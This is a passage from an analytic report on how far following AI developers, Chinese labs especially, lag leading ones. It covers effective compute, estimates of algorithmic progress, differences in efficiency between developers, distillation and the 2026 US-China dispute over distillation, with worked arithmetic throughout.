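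Reports disagree about when the rule takes effect. The Associated Press says immediately, Business Standard says 19 November, and Stan says once the Federal Register has published it. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license, a period that runs into February 2027. Models that Chinese developers release before then may still have been trained on rented clusters that the rule will later restrict.

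## Effective compute and how it changes the estimated lag

A compute lag counts every operation equally, whether a developer performed it in 2023 or 2026. But architectures, training methods and data have improved, so a model trained today needs far fewer operations to reach a given test score than one trained three years ago. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute also benefits from these improvements, so its actual lag is shorter than its compute lag. Researchers use a quantity called effective compute to estimate the difference.

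### Definition and history

The effective compute of a training run is its training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor:

E = C × A

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a chosen base year. If the compute needed for some test score falls threefold each year, a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 9e26 FLOP with 2024 as the base year. The choice of base year does not affect the ratio between two developers' effective compute, but the choice of test can, because a method can save a lot of compute on one test and very little on another.

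The idea goes back to the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020). In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they trained newer architectures until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and counted the operations this took. The best architecture of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7x a year (own arithmetic). It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

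Hernandez and Brown then combined this gain with the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. With an efficiency gain of about 25-fold over the same years (own arithmetic), they estimated that effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold. Nobody could check this estimate directly, because nobody in 2012 had trained a model with 7.5 million times the usual compute. The efficiency gain also depended on how long AlexNet's developers had trained it. AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold.

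Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended the measure to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started from a scaling law in which a model's error depends on its number of parameters and training tokens. They replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and fitted the result to 231 models published from 2012 to 2023. Compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective tokens.

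*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x (own arithmetic), and analysts usually round it to 3x. The estimate covers only pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a later calculation with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

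Models of AI takeoff use effective compute because they have to account for AI systems that improve algorithms. If such systems halved the compute needed to train a model, a count of operations would not show the improvement. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, spending on chips and research adds to a stock of effective compute, measured in "eFLOP". The stock determines which tasks AI can take over from workers, and the extra output pays for more investment.

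### The lag in effective compute

As before, let R be the ratio of the two developers' compute and g the yearly growth factor of frontier compute. Two more numbers are needed. Let Q be the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's, and let a be the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. The derivation is the same as for the compute lag, except that t years ago the leader's efficiency was also lower, at 1/a^t of its present value. Its effective compute was equal to the follower's when (g × a)^t was equal to R × Q, so

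lag = ln(R × Q) / ln(g × a)

Aspen trains with ten times Birch's compute. Frontier compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. If both developers use equally good methods, Q is 1 and the lag is

ln(10) / ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years, or 10 months (own arithmetic)

Measured by compute alone, Birch is 17 months behind Aspen. Seventeen months ago, Aspen trained with 1e26 FLOP, as Birch does now, but its methods then needed 4.8 times as much compute as today's for the same result, so Birch's model is much better than Aspen's was. Ten months ago, Aspen trained with about 2.5e26 FLOP, using methods about 2.5 times less efficient than today's. That run matched Birch's in effective compute, so the lag in effective compute is about 10 months (own arithmetic).

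Followers do not always have the leader's latest methods. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a closed model's innovations on the day of its release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. Academics needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. If Birch's methods are six months behind Aspen's, Aspen is √3, or about 1.7, times more efficient, and the lag rises to 13 months (own arithmetic).

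Birch could also be the more efficient of the two. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If Birch were three times as efficient, it would be only five months behind (own arithmetic).

These three results follow a simple pattern. The effective-compute lag is a weighted average of the compute lag and the age of the follower's methods relative to the leader's:

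lag = w × compute lag + (1 − w) × age of methods

where w = ln(g) / ln(g × a). With 5x growth in compute and 3x in efficiency, w is 0.59. If Birch's methods are six months old, the average of 17.2 months and six months with these weights is 12.6 months. A threefold advantage means that Birch's methods are a year ahead of Aspen's, so their age is minus 12 months. The plain compute lag is correct only when the follower's methods are as outdated as its compute, in this case by 17 months (own derivation).

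The same correction applies to the January 2025 comparison of Chinese and other language models. The roughly eightfold gap in training compute corresponded to 1.4 years on the leaders' trend. If Chinese developers had equally good methods and algorithms improved 3x a year, they were just under ten months behind in effective compute (own arithmetic).

Errors in a model's estimated compute also change the lag less under this measure. A threefold error shifts it by five months instead of eight (own arithmetic). But the analyst has to estimate two more numbers, Q and a, and both are much harder to measure than the growth of compute.

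### How fast algorithms improve

More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher than 3x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's regularly updated score, uses the same approach. The researchers then assumed that the score S of a model depends on its compute C as

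S = k × ln(C) + b

where k is how much the score rises with compute if the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe.

The estimate assumes that a model's capability score equals k ln(C) + b, where C is its training compute. k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, b could be calculated for other models, and at the frontier of capability it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

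This figure depends heavily on a dozen models from one company. Estimating k from Llama 2 gives progress of 4x a year, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1x, or no progress, to 50x. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to exclude it. They also estimated k from every model with known compute, which gave 2.7x a year. That method attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, because developers increased compute and improved their algorithms at the same time.

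The highest of the recent estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) starts with the first model to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. It then identifies each later model that reached the same score with less compute than any before it, and fits a line through these record-holders. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. This method uses no equation for how scores depend on compute.

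Repeating this for a range of scores with models from 2023 to 2025 gave a median of 16x a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgment, gave 57x, which the title rounds up. That average depends heavily on a single score level, 45 points, at which the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, it would be about 25x (own arithmetic). Taking other studies into account as well, MIRI estimates 20x a year overall, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

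Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, now puts his best guess at 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. This includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out. He says in the Epoch AI newsletter that his guess might change from day to day.

The table shows what these rates imply for Birch, whose compute is a tenth of Aspen's, if frontier compute grows 5x a year.

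| Algorithmic progress | Equal methods | Methods six months old | Follower three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 17 months | 9 months |
| 3x a year | 10 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 6x a year | 8 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 10x a year | 7 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 16x a year | 6 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 60x a year | 5 months | 9 months | 3 months |

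(All own arithmetic.)

Even very different rates of algorithmic progress give fairly similar lags, because the formula uses logarithms. For a follower with equal methods, Ho's interval of 2x to 50x gives a lag of 12 months at the low end and 5 months at the high end (own arithmetic). Raising the rate from no progress to 3x shortens the lag more than raising it from 3x to 60x.

Faster algorithmic progress helps a follower less if its methods are older. The age of the follower's methods has a weight of 41 per cent in the lag when algorithms improve 3x a year, and 72 per cent when they improve 60x. At 60x, a developer whose methods are six months old needs almost eight times as much compute as the leader for the same result. Methods that old would account for almost half of Birch's nine-month lag at 60x, compared with about a fifth of its 13-month lag at 3x (own arithmetic).

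### Reaching an old level and reaching a new one

MIRI measures what it calls catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic improvements raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well older methods would have performed with today's compute, which researchers can only estimate by extrapolating from smaller runs.

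Followers can catch up faster by learning from the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability for about 3 per cent of the compute. On a chart of compute against capability, this looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But a developer could not have used distillation to get thirty times the effective compute from the teacher's full budget, because there was no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI acknowledges that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded the distilled models they could identify from their main estimate, but including them barely changed the result (5x instead of 6x).

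An analyst needs the catch-up rate to estimate when Aspen first reached the level that Birch can reach today, because Birch can learn from Aspen's published methods and model outputs. Predicting how quickly Aspen will advance from its present level requires the frontier rate, since the 60x catch-up rate would greatly exaggerate how fast Aspen's effective compute is growing.

The measured catch-up rate also depends on how efficiently the first model to reach a level used its compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to score 45, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with far less compute. Grok 3 had probably used more compute than it needed, as Epoch AI also suspects, since algorithms had not improved tenfold in a week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader argued that such models were the main cause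 of the result and that catching up with an efficient leader would be slower. MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the reader withdrew the claim that these two models were the main cause.

Other objections are harder to answer. Developers of later models have had more opportunity to tune them to popular benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Later models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which spend more compute on each answer. In MIRI's own check, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a model seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to use because it writes much longer answers. This higher cost of serving users offsets some of the saving in training, and effective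 compute leaves it out.

### Dependence on the test

Because A is defined for a fixed level of performance, its value depends on how performance is measured. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller Qwen models reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. A developer that used this technique would have very different effective compute on the two benchmarks. If Birch were ten times as efficient as Aspen on mathematics and three times as efficient on science, its lag would be zero on mathematics and five months on science (own arithmetic).

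Averaging over many benchmarks reduces this problem. In the 2025 study, a single capability score per model predicted results on individual benchmarks fairly well, explaining on average 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. An average can hide such differences between two developers, and it would change if different benchmarks were selected.

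A more basic objection is that effective compute partly measures the capability it is supposed to predict. The algebra of the 2025 study makes this explicit. A model's efficiency factor is e^(b/k), and multiplying it by the model's compute gives

C × e^(b/k) = e^(S/k)

Compute no longer appears on the right-hand side (own derivation). For an individual model, effective compute calculated this way is its capability score on a different scale. An analyst who derives Birch's efficiency from its test scores therefore learns nothing about compute by finding that effective compute explains Birch's capability well. The resulting lag is a capability lag, for the same reason as when an analyst infers raw compute from test scores.

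There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to measure efficiency experimentally, by training small models with and without an innovation and comparing the compute they need. The other is to apply the same field-wide rate of efficiency improvement to every developer, as in the case of equal methods above. The lag then depends only on compute and a general trend, so comparing it with test scores is a meaningful check.

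The second approach treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient. Ho concedes that this assumption, which his 2024 study makes, is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. If companies with more compute also tend to have better methods, a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

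### Gains that grow with scale

The formula also applies the same efficiency factor to all training runs of a given date, whatever their size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tested individual innovations on small models to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

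The researchers took a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Few of the improvements reduced the compute needed by more than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM, an older architecture that Transformers replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Adding published estimates for innovations that the researchers did not test still gave a total reduction of less than 100-fold.

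In experiments with LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the efficiency gap between the two widened with compute. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, the total efficiency gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

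Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may be compute growth counted a second time, which would affect the estimated lag. Suppose Aspen and Birch both train the same kind of Transformer and nobody invents anything new. If compute grows 4.1x a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the frontier model becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, only because larger runs benefit more from the architecture. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer does not change.

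At 4.1x growth, Birch's tenfold gap is a lag of 20 months. An analyst who entered the 63 per cent as algorithmic progress and assumed equal efficiency would get 15 months, although no methods had improved. The assumption of equal efficiency is wrong because Birch trains at a tenth of Aspen's scale, so it gains 2.2 times less than Aspen from using a Transformer instead of an LSTM. Setting Q to 2.2 returns the lag to 20 months (own arithmetic). To the extent that measured progress comes from scale, the ten-month lag calculated for equal methods at 3x progress is too short, and the correct lag is closer to 17 months.

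The evidence for a large effect is limited. The experiments used at most 1e18 FLOP, and less than 1e17 for LSTMs, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope of the LSTM curve would change those figures a great deal, and the researchers say that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale. They did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress, because models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and a pure scale effect cannot explain that improvement.

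Earlier studies could not settle this question either. Ho and colleagues (2024) tried versions of their model in which the benefit of scale changes over time, which predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose. The 2025 study had too few frontier models at different scales to test the assumption. *GATE* lists the assumption among its model's limitations.

The switch from LSTMs matters little in itself for a comparison between developers in 2026, because every serious competitor made it years ago. The comparison depends more on whether recent innovations also favour large runs, and nobody has published a test of that at frontier scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, avoids the effect of scale by holding the amount of data and model size constant, and finds progress of only about 1.6x a year. With algorithmic progress at that rate,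 a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 13 months behind (own arithmetic).

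## How much efficiency differs between developers

To calculate a lag in effective compute, an analyst needs Q, the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's. The earlier examples assumed a value for Q. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the efficiency of individual developers from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the dataset also includes closed models from other sources.

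### A regression with developer effects

The researchers fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. δ has one value for each of three release periods and captures progress shared by the whole field. ν has one value for each developer, and Mertens and colleagues call it the developer's "secret sauce", which may consist of better data, training methods, engineering or teacher models. ε is the remainder for each individual model.

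Multiplying compute by ten raises the left-hand side by β, which is 0.79. A developer effect of ν is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/0.79). DeepSeek's effect is 0.28, so the study estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the comparison group of small developers.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
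| Nvidia | 61x | 41x to 92x |
| Microsoft | 61x | 37x to 99x |
| 01.AI | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| xAI | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Google | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Meta | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

(Intervals and most factors are own arithmetic from the study's coefficients and standard errors, with β held fixed.)

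The intervals for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to rank these companies against any other developer. Microsoft and Nvidia stand out more clearly, but the largest differences occur among smaller models, and a factor of 61 probably does not apply to frontier models. The three Chinese developers (01.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are spread over most of the range, so the study does not support the idea that Chinese developers as a group are more efficient or less efficient than others.

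DeepSeek's factor is probably too low. The researchers calculated compute as six times parameters times tokens, and their figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches the result of using all 671 billion of the model's parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, so the figure is about 18 times too high. In the table, OpenAI is 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, which would add seven months to DeepSeek's lag if each year frontier compute grows 5x and algorithms improve 3x. If the error affected all of DeepSeek's models equally, DeepSeek would instead be about four times as efficient as OpenAI, and its lag would be six months shorter than if the two were equally efficient (own arithmetic). The study therefore cannot establish which company is more efficient.

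### Compute at the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores and developer effects explain 14 to 18 per cent. Almost half remains unexplained. Compute matters much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77 per cent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88 per cent of the score of GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. They summarize this as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier.

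Their breakdown of the improvement between these two models is easier to check. The left-hand side of the equation rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3, while model-specific effects subtracted 1.3.

However, the study had to rely on an outside website's compute estimates for many closed models. It puts GPT-4.5 at 4e27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute contributes at most 2.2. The study also finds a flatter slope of 0.47 for the larger half of the major developers' models. With that slope and the lower compute figure, compute would contribute 1.3, or about half the gain (own arithmetic). Errors in the compute figures may have flattened the slope, so half is likely too low.

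The researchers repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from that website and again found that compute was the main factor. But the top model in this version is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure is inflated. Correcting that figure while leaving the slope unchanged would reduce compute's share of V3's gain over Llama 2 70B from about four-fifths to about a quarter (own arithmetic). Compute is still the most plausible main cause of progress at the frontier, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent depends on some of the least certain numbers in the data.

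Efficiency matters more below the frontier. Early in the period, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent used 10^23.1 FLOP. Later, the smallest used 10^21.4, a fifty-fold reduction. Developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction. A developer that only wants to match an older capability can therefore gain a lot from good methods, while one that wants to set a new record also needs compute.

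### Judging a developer by one model

Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues pooled models from the ten major developers and removed the effects of developer and period. They find that a model at the 90th percentile turns compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the ratio is 186.

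A single model is therefore a poor guide to its developer's efficiency. Suppose Aspen and Birch are equally efficient on average, and an analyst compares one model from each. If the spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the analyst has a one-in-five chance of wrongly finding that one company is more than 14 times as efficient as the other. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, that error would shift the estimated lag by a year. With ten models from each company, the corresponding error is 2.3-fold, which would shift the lag by less than four months (own arithmetic).

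GPT-4.5, for example, was about 44 times less efficient relative to OpenAI's average than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's (own arithmetic from the model-specific effects). An analyst who knew only GPT-4.5 would conclude that OpenAI used compute badly. But any error in a model's compute counts as a difference in efficiency, so if the study overstated GPT-4.5's compute eightfold, the difference would shrink to between five- and sixfold (own arithmetic).

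The true spread among carefully trained flagship models is probably narrower than 41-fold, because the measured spread includes data errors and models that developers tuned for special purposes rather than for academic questions. But analysts who compare single models make the same kinds of errors and often have worse compute figures.

The study's main results rest on one benchmark, and the data end before most reasoning models came out. The researchers excluded ten early reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute. The study also estimates a single fixed effect for each developer over the whole period, so it cannot show whether a company's methods improved between 2023 and 2025.

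### Inventing better methods

Chinese companies and developers of open models often have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways to make up for such a gap: inventing better methods, copying the leader's, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Each shortens the lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, Q does not change.

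A shortage of compute gives followers a reason to use it efficiently. Small training runs also make it less risky to try an untested idea, since a failure wastes less compute. DeepSeek's notable innovations include MLA, a more efficient attention mechanism, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

Analysts who credit Chinese efficiency make a similar argument. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group, who says that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to reduce the complexity of attention calculations "by an order of magnitude".

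More efficient attention can explain only a small part of a tenfold gap in training compute. In Llama 3.1 405B, attention accounted for about 6 per cent of the operations, so cutting those operations tenfold would have saved about 5 per cent. The saving is larger in reinforcement learning with long answers. For R1, Epoch AI counted eight operations per parameter and token instead of six because of attention, which suggests a saving of about a fifth (own arithmetic). Efficient attention helps most in serving users, and some of the other evidence for Chinese efficiency also concerns serving. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks business use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The price of using a model is weak evidence of how much compute went into training it, although more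 efficient serving frees chips for research.

Leaders have advantages of their own in finding new methods. They can run more experiments, which take up most of AI companies' compute spending, and can test whether an idea still works at large scale. Some innovations, such as the Transformer, also save more compute in larger runs. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, DeepSeek's pay is about half that of the other two companies.

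Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern Transformer-based language models, but concedes that these ideas may not have required much compute to discover. The record still gives little reason to expect followers to innovate faster than leaders, and of the three routes, only inventing better methods could take a follower past the frontier.

### Copying the leader's methods

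Knowledge spreads between companies when researchers talk, change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to work out how to do it. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and 4e25 for o1, a tenfold difference, but it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

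A copy may also perform worse than the original. Academics reproduced much of AlphaFold 2 within seven months, using about half as much compute by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Their system scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

Economists consider such spillovers important, though hardly large enough to offset a tenfold gap. One study that Epoch AI cites finds that when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Market value is a very indirect measure of compute efficiency. More direct evidence comes from MiniMax and Zhipu, which still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If copying worked well enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

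Leaders can copy as well. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and researchers at the large American companies read the literature. Researchers also move between leaders and followers in both directions. Epoch AI reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, the companies with the most compute may also be among the fastest to copy. Spillovers probably keep a follower's methods from falling far behind, which puts Q closer to 1, but they do little to push it below 1.

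### What distillation saves

Distillation favours the follower much more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Competitors usually see only the text that a closed model produces, and most people now use "distillation" for training on that text too.

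DeepSeek used R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to reason. Epoch AI compares their scores.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability in competition mathematics but lost more than half its score on the science questions.

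The extra training took very little compute. It used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that is about 8e20 FLOP, roughly 800 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of R1's own reinforcement learning (own arithmetic). But the Qwen models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, which distillation did not replace, so distillation reduced total compute by a much smaller factor than it reduced compute for the final stage.

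Evidence on broader abilities is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because distillation was only one part of the training method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, judging by their speed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

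These cases measure different kinds of saving, in training data for Olmo 3 and in parameters for the mini models. The essay's guess that the saving is several-fold but not tenfold rests on such evidence. If methods were otherwise equal, a sixfold saving would shorten Birch's lag from ten months to just over two (this report's calculation).

The author doubts that distillation saves a follower tenfold in training compute, partly because smaller student models lose more of the teacher's ability, and partly because developers can tune distilled models to do well on particular tests. A follower also needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning across many kinds of tasks. The leader can keep its best model private, so the follower has to distill from an older one. The author does not rule out that a follower could close a tenfold gap, particularly after another breakthrough as large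 as reasoning models.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

Chinese developers' use of American models became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives, and in June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. The legal and security journal Just Security concluded from the February disclosures that engineering alone did not explain China's efficiency gains.

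In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes the technology adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, while covert, industrial-scale distillation is unacceptable. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests K3 learned from text that Claude wrote, though this text could have come from the public internet, and it does not show how much of K3's ability came from that text. Researchers interviewed in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi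 K3* (2026) objected that officials had produced no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortens development and reduces its cost.

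Distillation probably mattered mainly in post-training, judging by the reported volume. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is under 1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 (own arithmetic), though the AI researcher Nathan Lambert believes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Distillation could well be central to how a company teaches its models to reason or write code, but the company would still have to supply most of the training compute itself.

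The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data acquired through distillation. The count of operations for V3 is the same wherever the data came from. The list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 includes Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out months after the original R1, so the agencies may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

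China's Commerce Ministry responded before the companies did, calling the accusations groundless, saying that companies worldwide use distillation, and threatening countermeasures (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026). By November, several leading Chinese developers had disputed that distillation was behind their progress (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*).

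American companies disagree about how far restrictions should go. Caixin reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July defending distillation as an essential technique and asking for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction. Meta then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and openly said it had trained the model using distillation.

For measuring a lag, whether followers can continue distilling leaders' models matters more than whether distillation is lawful. Catching up through distillation leaves a developer better placed to overtake the leader with an innovation of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", but that would follow only if they did nothing else.

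Leading developers have been making distillation harder. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models in April 2026. The September advisory recommended improving detection and subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. Developers are also increasingly hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that this has become a problem for DeepSeek.

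If Birch lost a threefold advantage from distillation, its lag would go back up from five months to ten (own arithmetic). This would happen gradually, since Birch's existing models and training data would keep their gains from earlier distillation. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with an earlier estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. That forecast also reflects tighter limits on chips, and it does not separate their effect from the effect of losing distillation.

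## Compute lags compared with capability lags

Chinese developers are much closer to American ones in test scores than in training compute. On Epoch AI's index, their models have been seven months behind on average. DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, was about two and a half years behind in training compute in April 2026, or just over three years if the lag is measured by the dates of past models. Most of the difference between the test-score and compute lags comes from efficient methods that both leaders and followers use, but the tests also don't measure part of the American lead.

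### Capability lags in 2025 and 2026

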